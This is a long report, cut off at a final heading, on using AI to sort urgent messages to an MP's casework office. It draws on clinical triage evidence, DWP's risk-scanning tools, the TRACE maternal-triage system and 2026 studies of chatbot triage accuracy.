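An over-triage rate of 29% is similar to what trauma services deliberately accept. Ambulance crews have to decide whether to take an injured person to a specialist trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. The American College of Surgeons' benchmarks allow under-triage of about 5% of seriously injured patients and over-triage of roughly 25% to 35% of the others. Taking a patient with bruises to a trauma centre mostly wastes money and staff time, but a patient with internal bleeding may die in a hospital that has no trauma team. Crews can't avoid both mistakes with what they know at the roadside, so they lean towards over-triage because it does less harm.

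Casework offices can use that reasoning but not the trauma benchmarks themselves. In the invented queue of 1,000 messages, a system that met those benchmarks would catch 19 of the 20 urgent messages and raise up to 343 false alarms, or about 18 for each urgent message it found. Few offices could read that many flagged messages promptly.

Over-triage can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2002, the trauma surgeon Eric Frykberg compared a small set of terrorist bombings and found that more of the critically injured died where over-triage was higher. Other differences between the bombings may explain part of this, but people with minor injuries plausibly delayed care for those with serious ones. A casework queue that never clears is more like those hospitals than like an ordinary night of ambulance work. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone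 triage*, a review, recommends both minimal under-triage and an acceptably low rate of over-triage.

### Triage by telephone

Telephone triage is closer to casework because the person sorting can't see the patient. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review that found it safe for 97% of patients who contacted out-of-hours services. The figure fell to 89% for patients with urgent needs and 46% in high-risk groups, so here too the overall average overstates safety for the people who most need help.

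England's NHS 111 helpline sorts many calls twice. A call handler without clinical training works through questions on a computer, then refers about half of callers to an urgent care service, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls back and assesses them again. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls that went through both stages. Call handlers decided that 70,428 callers needed care within two hours, and 20.8% of those callers went to an emergency department within the next day. Clinicians judged only 19,984 callers to be that urgent, and 46.0% of them went to an emergency department within the next day.

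The clinicians raised fewer false alarms but missed more people. Emergency departments judged that 3,003 of the callers who came in needed very urgent or immediate care. Call handlers had marked 52.5% of them for care within an hour, and clinicians had marked 23.2%. The study may make the clinicians look slightly better on false alarms than they were, since they spoke to callers last and people are more likely to go to hospital after a nurse tells them to. It also leaves out callers whom the handlers had sent straight to emergency care.

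The odds of under-triaging someone who then went into hospital varied widely between clinicians, and were about 16 times higher near the top of the range than near the bottom. They were also 71% higher between midnight and 6am, and 66% higher for calls under five minutes than for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Using one AI for every message would remove the differences between readers, but any kind of urgent message it tended to miss would be missed across the whole queue.

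The short calls suggest that asking more questions helps, although clinicians may also hurry calls that sound minor. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* cites studies in which better communication was associated with more accurate decisions. Someone reading an email can't hear the sender struggling for breath, and has to write back or phone to ask a question.

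### Urgent requests on routine forms

Since October 2025, general practices in England have had to keep their online request forms open from 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays. The forms are for non-urgent appointments, medication queries and administration, but patients also use them for emergencies. In Pulse's *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn*, a Norfolk doctor describes a patient who used a change-of-address form to report vomiting blood all weekend. A man who couldn't breathe used a form for non-urgent conditions and could have waited behind 70 others. Another practice received a message from a suicidal patient at 6.25pm, five minutes before the forms closed.

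These are anecdotes from a survey of 431 doctors and practice managers, and people with bad experiences had more reason to respond. A larger survey supports them. In the *Survey of GP practices in England* (2025) by the BMA, the doctors' union, 70% of practices reported medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent ones that patients had submitted as routine. The BMA was in dispute with the government over the forms at the time. NHS England replied to Pulse that patients were more satisfied at practices already offering online access, and that it had given practices guidance on safeguards.

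Telling people not to use a form for emergencies evidently doesn't stop them. According to the BMA, the doctors' union, when the software rejected an urgent request, some patients changed their answers until it went through. The BMA had asked for free-text boxes to be removed, which might lead some patients to phone instead. But staff also learned from the free-text box that someone was vomiting blood. A casework office would do better to keep the box and have every form, even change-of-address forms, read for signs of danger.

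The rate of harm from remote requests is uncertain. In *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023) analysed 95 safety incidents, almost all involving telephone calls, and described such incidents as extremely rare. In *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, also found few reports of serious harm from online forms. But staff told HSSIB about harmful cases that they hadn't always reported, so the true number is probably higher.

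Payne and colleagues describe an incident, with details changed to protect the patient, in which a woman 28 weeks pregnant phoned NHS 111 about leaking urine and the call handler followed the script for urinary problems. Her waters had broken early, but neither the handler nor the clinician who assessed her next realised it. An AI that files a message under "housing payment" and then looks only for housing problems could make the same mistake.

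### While people wait

A triage level can go out of date before anyone sees the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association therefore allows a nurse to change it while the patient waits. The nurse must record what changed, why the level changed and what they did about it.

Remote services find this harder because they learn of a change only if the patient contacts them again and someone connects the two messages. HSSIB describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who asked for help online and got a non-urgent referral. The skin problem then worsened, and the patient sent a second request that didn't repeat the history. Administrative staff assumed the hospital was already following the patient up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient eventually needed complex surgery. A second message from someone already in the queue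 can look like a duplicate even though it reports a worsening problem, so an AI should read both messages together and score the whole case again.

In another case, Mark Simpson's GP referred him urgently to a heart clinic, but the hospital's triage process downgraded the referral to routine, according to Deka Chambers' *Coroner’s safety report sent to Secretary of State and Royal College* (2026). Simpson also called NHS 111 about chest pain that had lasted roughly seven hours. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mark Simpson Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) says his practice didn't add the report of that call to his medical record, so a GP reviewing the record would not have known about it. He died of heart failure in October 2025.

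Some messages get no triage. Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice on 14 November 2023 to say he was having trouble breathing. Three days later, the practice emailed to ask whether he still needed an appointment, and two days after that he was found dead from pneumonia. Mutch (2024), in *Allan Hamilton*, concluded that he probably wouldn't have died when he did if a doctor had seen him on the day he wrote. The practice had no system for tracking emails and no clear way of sorting them.

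Safety-netting is meant to protect people between contacts. *Diagnostic safety-netting* (Almond, Mant and Thompson, 2009) recommends telling patients that the diagnosis is uncertain, exactly what to look out for, how to get more help and how long recovery should take. The advice works only if it covers the right danger. Payne and colleagues describe a woman who became breathless six weeks after a caesarean. Her practice told her to take a Covid test and call 111 if she developed a fever, pain or a productive cough. She died the next day from a blood clot in her lung. The warning signs she was given fitted an infection and didn't include the breathlessness she already had.

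Safety-netting also relies on the patient noticing a change and reaching someone who will answer. In another of the incidents, a receptionist promised a breathless woman an emergency call-back, then got distracted and never put her on the doctor's list, and the woman died that afternoon. An automatic holding reply can send the same promise to thousands of people, so it should include one only if the system has already created the call-back task and assigned it to someone.

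### Suicide can't be forecast person by person

An AI that estimated each sender's risk of suicide and put the highest scores first would be relying on a kind of prediction that psychiatry has tried for decades with poor results. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from half a century of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. Machine learning hasn't solved the problem. Spittal and colleagues found in PLOS Medicine in 2025 that algorithms put more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide in the low-risk group. About 6% of the people in the high-risk group later died by suicide.

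Suicide is hard to predict partly because it is rare, even among people at raised risk. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 people treated for self-harm will die by suicide within a year, and that a tool correctly classifies 80% of those who will die and 80% of those who won't. The tool labels 203 people high-risk, and 199 of them survive the year. One of the five who die is in the low-risk group, which staff have been told to worry about less.

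In its 2022 guideline on self-harm (NG225), NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, tells staff not to use risk scales or sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Staff should focus instead on the person's needs and how to keep them safe. The guideline is for health and social care, but a benefit office has even less information to base a forecast on.

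An AI should still take what people write seriously. The Emergency Severity Index puts suicidal patients at level 2 because of their current state, without estimating who will die. An AI should likewise flag any message that discloses suicidal thoughts, and it should never move that message down because the sender lacks the usual risk factors. The flag should quote the words that prompted it and name the practical problem, such as a stopped payment, so that staff can deal with both. In the last line of Message A, the sender writes that the rent won't be anyone's problem for much longer, which is reason enough for a staff member to contact them and ask what they meant.

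An office with several such messages still has to choose which to answer first. It should answer someone who writes that they have taken an overdose, or plan to tonight, before someone who describes months of despair. Ordering them this way is arguably a forecast too, but it rests on what the person has said about the next few hours, and everyone else still gets a reply.

### What carries over to casework

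Some facts in casework can serve the same purpose as vital signs because they don't depend on how well someone describes their situation. These include the date on a refusal letter, the day a payment stopped and an existing marker on the file. No check based on tone would flag Message B as urgent, since it politely asks the MP's office not to treat it that way, but the date on the attached refusal should. An AI should check such facts after reading the message and use them only to raise its urgency.

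The index's third question shouldn't carry over to casework. Under it, patients who need little work get a lower level, which is reasonable once the nurse has ruled out danger. But a very small job can be the most urgent one in a casework queue. Filing an appeal form may take ten minutes and save somebody's home if it's done before the deadline.

Legal and financial harm also develops differently from illness. A patient who gets sicker may show signs of it, but a right to appeal doesn't visibly change before it expires. The system should therefore re-triage a case not only when a new message arrives but also as a deadline approaches, even if the sender hasn't written again.

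The biggest difference between clinical triage and casework in an MP's office is the staff. The Emergency Nurses Association intends its index for nurses with experience in both emergency care and triage, and NHS 111 can let call handlers err on the side of caution because clinicians assess many of the calls again. An MP's office usually has no second assessment of this kind. A cautious AI would pass its false alarms to caseworkers who, in many offices, are new to the job and have little training in mental illness or immigration law. They would need to be able to call somebody with that training before marking an alarm as false.

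## Systems that scan a queue for signs of risk

DWP already runs software that looks for people at risk in two of its queues, and health services in India and California use similar tools on messages from patients. The tools work quite differently, and their designs largely determine which urgent messages they can find and whether staff can work out why a tool missed one.

### Weighted phrases in the Universal Credit journal

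Claimants send about 2 million Universal Credit journal messages a month. Specialist staff used to flag the worrying ones by hand, which took more than 24 hours. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025, software now flags them.

It searches each message for words and phrases on a list. Each has a weight, which DWP calculated from past messages and which is higher the more strongly the phrase points to urgency. The software adds the weights of the phrases it finds to a starting value and turns the total, *s*, into a probability. This method is logistic regression, and its formula is:

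p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The starting value is low because most messages aren't urgent. Suppose it is −5, "no food" has a weight of 2, and "can't go on" has a weight of 3.5. A message containing only "no food" totals −3, which gives a probability of about 5%. A message containing both phrases totals 0.5, which gives about 62%. With a threshold of 20%, the software would flag only the second message. These numbers are invented, since DWP doesn't publish its phrases, weights or threshold.

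Case managers see flagged messages in red on the dashboard that lists their caseload. They can remove a flag, or add one to a message the software missed, and DWP can use their corrections to retrain the model. They should still read and answer everything else. DWP says they check the dashboard "periodically", so nobody sees a message flagged on Saturday night until somebody logs in.

In 2024 the tool had 79.7% recall and 15.3% precision. DWP expected low precision because urgent messages are so rare. At this volume, even 80% recall could leave many of them unflagged every month.

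The recall figure is probably too high. DWP trained the model on past messages, using its specialists' old flags to label them urgent or non-urgent. The data contained 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of about 5.35 million others. But the specialists had flagged only messages that contained particular keywords. DWP acknowledges that some urgent messages without those keywords may therefore be labelled non-urgent.

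A claimant might have written, "I've given the dog to my sister and paid everyone back." If no keyword matched, the model learned from that message as an example of a safe one. Enough messages like it would lower the weights of phrases that should cause concern.

The same gap distorts the test, because DWP tested the model on a fifth of the same data. Suppose the test contains 150 urgent messages, 100 with a keyword and 50 without, and the model flags 80 of the first group and 5 of the second. DWP would calculate a recall of 80%, although the model caught only 85 of 150, or 57%. It would also count the extra five as false alarms, so precision would look slightly worse than it was. DWP doesn't explain how it decided which messages were truly urgent when it calculated the 2024 figures, so nobody outside can tell how large the error is.

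The remedy is to have experienced people label messages that haven't been filtered by keyword. A health system in Northern California came closer to this by having nurses with triage experience label more than 20,000 patient messages to train its sorting software, according to *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*. This is harder when urgent messages are very rare. If 0.2% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 20,000 would include only about 40 urgent ones, which may be why offices fall back on keywords.

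DWP's tool can miss signs of risk in other ways. When preparing the training data, DWP removed emojis, punctuation, very common words and very rare ones. This may have removed "not" and "no", which are often on standard lists of common words, as well as unusual misspellings. DWP accepts that non-standard spelling can cause errors. The tool also processes each message without the claimant's file, which limits how much sensitive information it handles. But this means it can't connect a missed appointment with an earlier request for a home visit, as somebody needed to do for Jodey Whiting.

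### Testing a label against a letter

Paper post is harder to scan because some of it is handwritten and it can be about anything. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from November 2025, describes a tool that processes about 25,000 documents a day, mostly letters that aren't on the department's own forms. The tool converts each scanned page, including any handwriting, into text and removes personal details. A language model then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, drug and alcohol misuse, and financial hardship.

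The model is BART, which Facebook's AI researchers published in 2019 and which is much smaller than current language models. DWP uses a version trained to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To use this version as a classifier, a developer turns each label into a sentence, so "financial hardship" might become "This letter is about financial hardship." The model then estimates the probability that this sentence follows from what a claimant has written, such as "I've had nothing to eat since Sunday and the meter has run out." If the probability is high enough, the letter goes on a list for staff.

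Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the category. This method therefore avoids the fault in the journal tool's training data. The results depend on how the developer words the label, and DWP had to test synonyms as well as thresholds. A person in danger can also write a letter that isn't "about" danger.

Staff get a daily report listing a reference number and a theme for each document. An analytics team checks the report and passes cases to the teams that handle each benefit, who can open the scanned letter and decide what to do. So a suicidal person's letter has to go through the post, the scanner, the daily report and the analytics team before it reaches anyone who can help.

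DWP tested the tool on very little real post. During development it used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples, and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP made sure the model handled the test set without failure, but it also used the test documents to adjust the thresholds, which makes a perfect score easier to get. A perfect score on 15 documents is also weak evidence, since a model that misses 18% of letters on a theme would still get all 15 right about one time in 20.

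Synthetic letters may also be easier to read than real ones. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, compared 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, with 41 scenarios written by doctors. Colloquial language appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the doctors' scenarios. The doctors' scenarios were harder in some ways, since they used more abbreviations and left more context unstated. Still, a tool that has processed only two real letters has had little exposure to how claimants write.

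After launch, staff manually reviewed the model's outputs every day, and DWP reports that adjusting the thresholds improved precision. If staff reviewed only the letters on the daily list, they could find false alarms but not letters the model had missed. The adjustments may also have lowered recall, which this kind of review wouldn't reveal. DWP has published no recall or precision figures for the scanner and reports that it found no key risk at any stage.

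DWP removes names, "protected characteristics" and other personal data from a letter before the model reads it. In British equality law, those characteristics include disability and pregnancy. If the software removes every mention of them, it may delete the reason a letter is urgent.

### A model that extracts and rules that decide

Noora Health, a nonprofit that trains families in India to care for patients, now uses separate steps to read a message and judge its urgency. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. At first, a language model read each message alongside a list of danger signs and decided whether it was an emergency. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that they replaced this system because someone had to read the model's reasoning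 for each message it got wrong to understand the mistake, and the team had to rerun a full evaluation after any change to the prompt.

The new system, TRACE, first translates the message into English. A language model then picks out symptoms from a fixed vocabulary in which clinicians have matched 745 ways of describing a problem to 184 standard symptoms. For example, "Bachcha move nahi kar raha" becomes "reduced fetal movement". The model also notes relevant context, such as the stage of pregnancy. The final decision is always made by ordinary software rather than the language model, using 231 rules written by clinicians and the patient's stored profile as well as the message. Some symptoms, such as a seizure, are always an emergency, while others depend on what accompanies them. Burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever, and reduced fetal movement is an emergency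 only after the first three months.

Jagga and colleagues tested several versions on 427 real messages, of which 147 were emergencies. The counts below follow from the rates they published.

| Version | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Cost per message, before translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of danger signs in the prompt (old system) | 83 | 64 | 44 | 0.099 cents |
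| Clinicians' rules in the prompt | 123 | 24 | 87 | 0.060 cents |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 | 0.093 cents |

Recall rose from 0.565 with the old system to 0.810 with TRACE, but most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. When a language model was given the same rules and left to decide, its recall was 0.837, which was within the margin of error of TRACE's. An office that can't build a rule engine could therefore get much of the benefit by writing out its rules and putting them in a prompt, although separating the steps made mistakes easier to trace.

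The labels treated as correct are less certain than they appear in the table. Two clinicians labelled all 769 messages in the wider dataset and agreed on 83% of them, and the senior clinician decided the rest. Caseworkers labelling messages about debt or immigration would probably disagree at least as often.

Since June 2026, TRACE has processed 152,421 live messages and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as non-emergencies, a much lower share than in the test, where 38% of flags were false alarms. Live messages probably include more plainly routine questions, but Jagga and colleagues also acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure, and a busy nurse may not bother to correct a false alarm. Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, though they might not have noticed an increase. A trial of the wider WhatsApp service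 will measure patient outcomes.

The errors that Jagga and colleagues published show how a traceable system helps people tell which part failed and who should fix it. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 even though the model had correctly extracted severe hypertension. The relevant rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health, so clinicians needed to widen the rule. When another woman asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, the model wrongly recorded that she herself was short of breath, which was an error for the machine-learning team to fix.

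Clinicians have since added 48 rules without changing the language model. Jagga and colleagues consider it an advantage that adding rules no longer requires a full evaluation, but a new rule can still be too broad. One existing rule caused false alarms by treating any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency. An office using this design should at least run each new rule on past messages to see how many more it would flag.

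### Does a flag get people seen sooner?

The best evidence on speed comes from the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, which treats members of the Kaiser Permanente health plan. Its Smart Messaging Tool, in use since March 2023, labels patients' messages by topic and moves those describing serious symptoms to the top of the inbox. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports on a 2025 JAMA Network Open study of more than 3 million messages. The tool was accurate 81% of the time, compared with 44% for the older system, in which patients rated the urgency of their own messages. For the most serious messages, the wait fell from 22 hours to 5.

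TechTarget describes this as the time until a clinician responds, but The Permanente Federation's *Modern Healthcare Names Southern California Permanente Medical Group’s Khang Nguyen, MD* (2026) describes it as the time until a clinician first reviews the message. The federation represents the medical group, so its version is more likely to be right, and patients may have waited longer than this for an answer.

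The group also opened a central messaging hub staffed by clinicians, so the tool may not account for all 17 hours. An office that bought the software without hiring anyone to read the flagged messages might see a much smaller improvement. We also can't tell from the 81% accuracy figure how many serious messages the tool missed. The group deliberately accepted more false alarms for serious symptoms, which lowered the tool's scores on conventional measures.

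In The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*, Khang Nguyen, the doctor who led the work, gives the example of a patient who writes that they can't move their arm. Five hours would still be too long for that patient, because doctors generally have to give clot-dissolving drugs within about four and a half hours of a stroke. Email is not a safe way to report a stroke, even when a tool scans the inbox.

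### Tracing mistakes and paying for them

| Design | Can staff trace a miss? | Cost | What it tends not to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted phrases (Urgent Journal Messages) | Yes, to a missing phrase or a low weight, but data scientists have to fix it | Very little computing | Phrases not on the list, unusual spelling, the claimant's file |
| Labels tested against the text (Vulnerability Scanner) | Only partly. Developers can reword a label or move a threshold, but can't easily see why the model gave a low score | Modest computing, plus an analytics team to check the list | Hints, risks outside the eight themes, anything removed before the model reads the letter |
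| Extraction and rules (TRACE) | Yes, to the translation, the extraction, the context or a rule | About a tenth of a cent per message, plus experts' time | Situations missing from the vocabulary or the rules |
| Trained topic labels (Smart Messaging Tool) | Usually not, because a wrong label doesn't point to any one word or rule | Nguyen has found no financial return | Kinds of message that were rare in training |

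Computing is cheap in every case. At TRACE's rate, scanning the 2,000 emails that one MP's office can receive in a month would cost about $2 before any translation. But if a caseworker paid £15 an hour spends two minutes checking a false alarm, that costs the office 50p, several hundred times as much as scanning one email.

None of the designs is accurate enough to replace that caseworker. Basu and colleagues tested rules, logistic regression, more complex classifiers and three leading language models on the same 2,000 Medicaid messages, alone and in combination. None met the researchers' minimum for working without a clinician, which was catching 80% of hazards while leaving 80% of harmless messages unflagged. One combination caught 85.5% of the hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. The choice between designs should therefore depend heavily on what staff can do when the software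 is wrong, and extraction with written rules lets them do the most.

### A rule table for casework

A casework version of TRACE would extract facts such as a stopped payment, a threat of eviction or a refusal letter. It would take its context from attachments and the person's file, then apply rules like these:

| Fact in the message or attachment | Also required | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
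| The sender has taken an overdose or plans to harm themselves today | Nothing | Follow the emergency procedure now |
| The sender hints that they may not be around much longer | Nothing | A named member of staff contacts them today |
| A benefit payment has stopped | No food, heating or medicine | Treat as urgent |
| A refusal letter | The appeal period is still running, or the date is unreadable | Treat as urgent |
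| A bailiff's visit or eviction | A date within the next two weeks, or no date given | Treat as urgent |
| A missed appointment | An earlier request for a home visit, or a past risk marker | Hold any sanction or automatic letter until someone has spoken to the person |
| A change of address | An earlier note about domestic abuse | Hold the automatic confirmation and use a safe contact method |

The last two rows deal with vulnerability, so they change how staff handle a case without necessarily moving it up the queue. The time limits are examples. An office would have to set its own and check them against past cases.

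In India, the clinicians who wrote the rules already knew how to triage. An MP's office with few staff may have nobody who knows both housing law and immigration appeals, so it makes little sense for each office to write its own table. Advice charities could write a shared one, and offices could add local contacts and procedures. Each rule needs an owner, as in TRACE, because the law changes and an out-of-date rule will keep producing the same wrong answer.

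TRACE treats a message as a non-emergency if no rule applies. That is risky in casework, where people's problems are more varied than the symptoms covered by a maternity service. The language model should also be able to flag anything alarming that isn't in the table and quote the words that prompted the flag. It should never be able to cancel a flag that a rule has raised. The model's flags would add false alarms, but they would also show the people who maintain the table what they had left out.

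### Messages A, B and C

Since DWP doesn't publish its phrases or label wording, how its tools would handle the three invented messages is partly guesswork.

Message A is the rent query that ends "It won't be anyone's problem for much longer." The journal tool would probably miss it. The message contains no obvious keyword, and if specialists saw similar messages in the past, the training data may well have recorded them as safe. The Vulnerability Scanner would compare each label with the whole message, which is mostly about rent, so "suicide" would probably score low. "Financial hardship" might score high enough to put the message on the daily list, and a person who opened it could then notice the last line. A topic classifier like Permanente's might file the message under housing payments unless its training had included similar veiled remarks. Extraction and rules would catch it only if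 the vocabulary had an entry for such hints. If the vocabulary covered only explicit statements about suicide, the model might extract nothing.

In message B, the sender politely asks for an update, attaches a refusal letter and tells the MP's office not to treat the message as urgent. The journal tool might flag it by accident if "urgent" is on its list and the software drops common words such as "don't", because the remaining words would look like a request for urgent treatment. Otherwise, a system that reads only the covering note would find no sign of risk. The scanner might also read an enclosed letter, but the themes DWP names concern personal vulnerability, not legal deadlines. A system that combines extraction with rules could find the problem if it opens the attachment and passes the date to the rule.

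Message C is the change of address from the woman who has left an abusive partner, but no tool could tell that from the message alone. DWP's system for paper post would probably label it "change of address" and help it reach the right team sooner, but the dangerous confirmation could then go out sooner too. A rule could hold back that confirmation if her file had an earlier note about abuse and the system could access it. If she had never told the office about the abuse, every design would miss the risk, but the office could still protect her by leaving the new address out of all its confirmations.

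## How well language models judge urgency, and whose messages they misread

An office that uses a rule table still relies on a language model to extract the facts and flag anything alarming that the rules leave out, so it needs to know how well models judge urgency. Researchers published several large tests of this in 2026. Nearly all are medical, and most use invented patients. In many, the model advises the patient directly, whereas in a casework office it would sort messages for staff, but both tasks require much the same judgment about how soon somebody needs to act.

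### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot with messages based on 112 invented cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The chatbots included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, as well as older or open models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

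| Correct level | Rated correctly | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Emergency, now | 94.4% | Not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. When at least three-quarters of the clinicians who rated a case had called it an emergency, the chatbots missed it 8.1% of the time. Five of the 15 chatbots (Grok-3, Grok-4, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large and Qwen3) accounted for 17 of the 23 misses.

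In their explanations for these misses, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves. They still chose the lower level because the person had no active suicidal intent, wasn't violent, or lacked some other classic sign of an emergency. A claimant might write that she hasn't eaten since Thursday, can't work out how to use the cooker any more, and isn't suicidal. Her last remark rules out one danger at most, so an office should instruct its model never to lower a message's urgency because the sender hasn't mentioned suicide.

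Each chatbot also rated its own confidence, and the rating was "high" for all 23 missed emergencies. Because 95.6% of all ratings were "high", they are almost no help in identifying wrong answers. An office that passed only low-confidence messages to staff would not have caught any of these emergencies.

The chatbots gave 786 wrong answers, of which 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. They did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week. Four chatbots got none of those 28 cases right, though random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Some of these cases were debatable, since pairs of clinicians agreed on the level only 63.1% of the time across the whole set, and less often at the middle levels of urgency. But accuracy was still lowest there even among cases where the clinicians mostly agreed.

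Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. GPT-4o caught all 28 emergencies but had the lowest overall accuracy, 42.0%, because it rated so many other people as more urgent than they were. An office that bought a model based only on its emergency recall might get one that marks half the routine messages as urgent.

The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels. An office could therefore use a model's ranking and set its own cutoffs. Weilnhammer and colleagues tried something like this by fitting new cutoffs for each chatbot to one set of messages, then applying them to differently worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies, but nobody has yet tested the adjusted cutoffs on new cases.

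Real messages are harder to judge than the test messages, which an AI wrote after being told to include every fact needed to judge the urgency. The test messages had a median length of 564 words. Message A, the rent query with the ambiguous last line, has 44 words and leaves out the fact that matters most.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in Nature Medicine the following month. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, they wrote 60 scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether someone played down the symptoms. Over the 960 runs, the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies.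 Pulse puts the figure at 52% and reports that the tool correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases. In one asthma scenario, the tool's explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting.

The tool is also supposed to show an alert with a crisis line's number when a user may be suicidal. The alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when the user described how they intended to harm themselves. An office that relies on a supplier's built-in crisis detection should test it with messages that state a plan as well as messages of general despair.

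OpenAI told Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made a more specific objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, based on the released data. The 52% comes from the only four scenarios in which "emergency department now" was the single correct answer. Two were about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 rated the urgency too low, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. A doctor who audited the replication didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

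The Macquarie University team then ran the 60 original scenarios through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | The four emergencies: rated too low | All 60 scenarios: rated acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation and a confidence score | 16.7% | 81.8% |
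| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters and nothing else | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The same models can appear to miss a sixth or half of these emergencies. In the rewritten free-text version, the "missed" answers typically told the patient to get seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test was high. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to convert each answer into a letter on the scale. The scale had no level for that advice, and they chose "within 24–48 hours". Of all the free-text answers to the rewritten cases, 60% made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know.

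Asking for a letter sometimes produces the less safe result. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the 25 runs with a letter and recommended it in all 25 when writing freely. Both Claude models were correct in every run in both formats. The team had concluded from that experiment that natural wording "rescues" triage, but now accepts that this isn't true in general.

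The replication considerably weakens the 52% figure, but it doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, because the team couldn't get the product in Australia and tested other models instead. It also didn't examine the crisis alerts. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, on the same benchmark. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies overall, 25% when the prompts contained only symptoms, and none when they included objective clinical data such as test results.

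### Making a model choose one category

A casework office usually needs its model to output a single category, because software can't sort a queue by paragraphs of advice. The office can still avoid some of the problems seen in these studies.

The categories should match what staff can do. If a caseworker can phone someone the same afternoon, the list needs a "today" category. If the only choices are "emergency" and "within two days", the model has to send a same-day problem either to a team that handles overdoses or to one that may not open it for two days.

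The office should also record any condition the model places on its answer. A model writing freely about Message B, the polite request for an update, might answer that it is routine unless the attached letter is a refusal and the appeal period is still running. If the model has to choose one word, it may output "routine" and leave out the condition. The office could require one field for the category and another for the fact that would change it. A health chatbot has to ask the patient for that fact, but a casework office often already has it in an attachment or on file and can check it before anyone settles the category.

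Instructions can also help a model separate seriousness from urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone had to see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant rated 90.0% of the scenarios acceptably, the highest score in the study, though the team ran this only once. The same distinction applies to casework, where a routine form due today is more urgent than an eviction ten weeks away, even though the eviction is more serious.

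An office should test the model in the exact answer format it will use. A supplier's recall figure from free-text answers may be far too high or too low for a system that returns one word.

### Newer models

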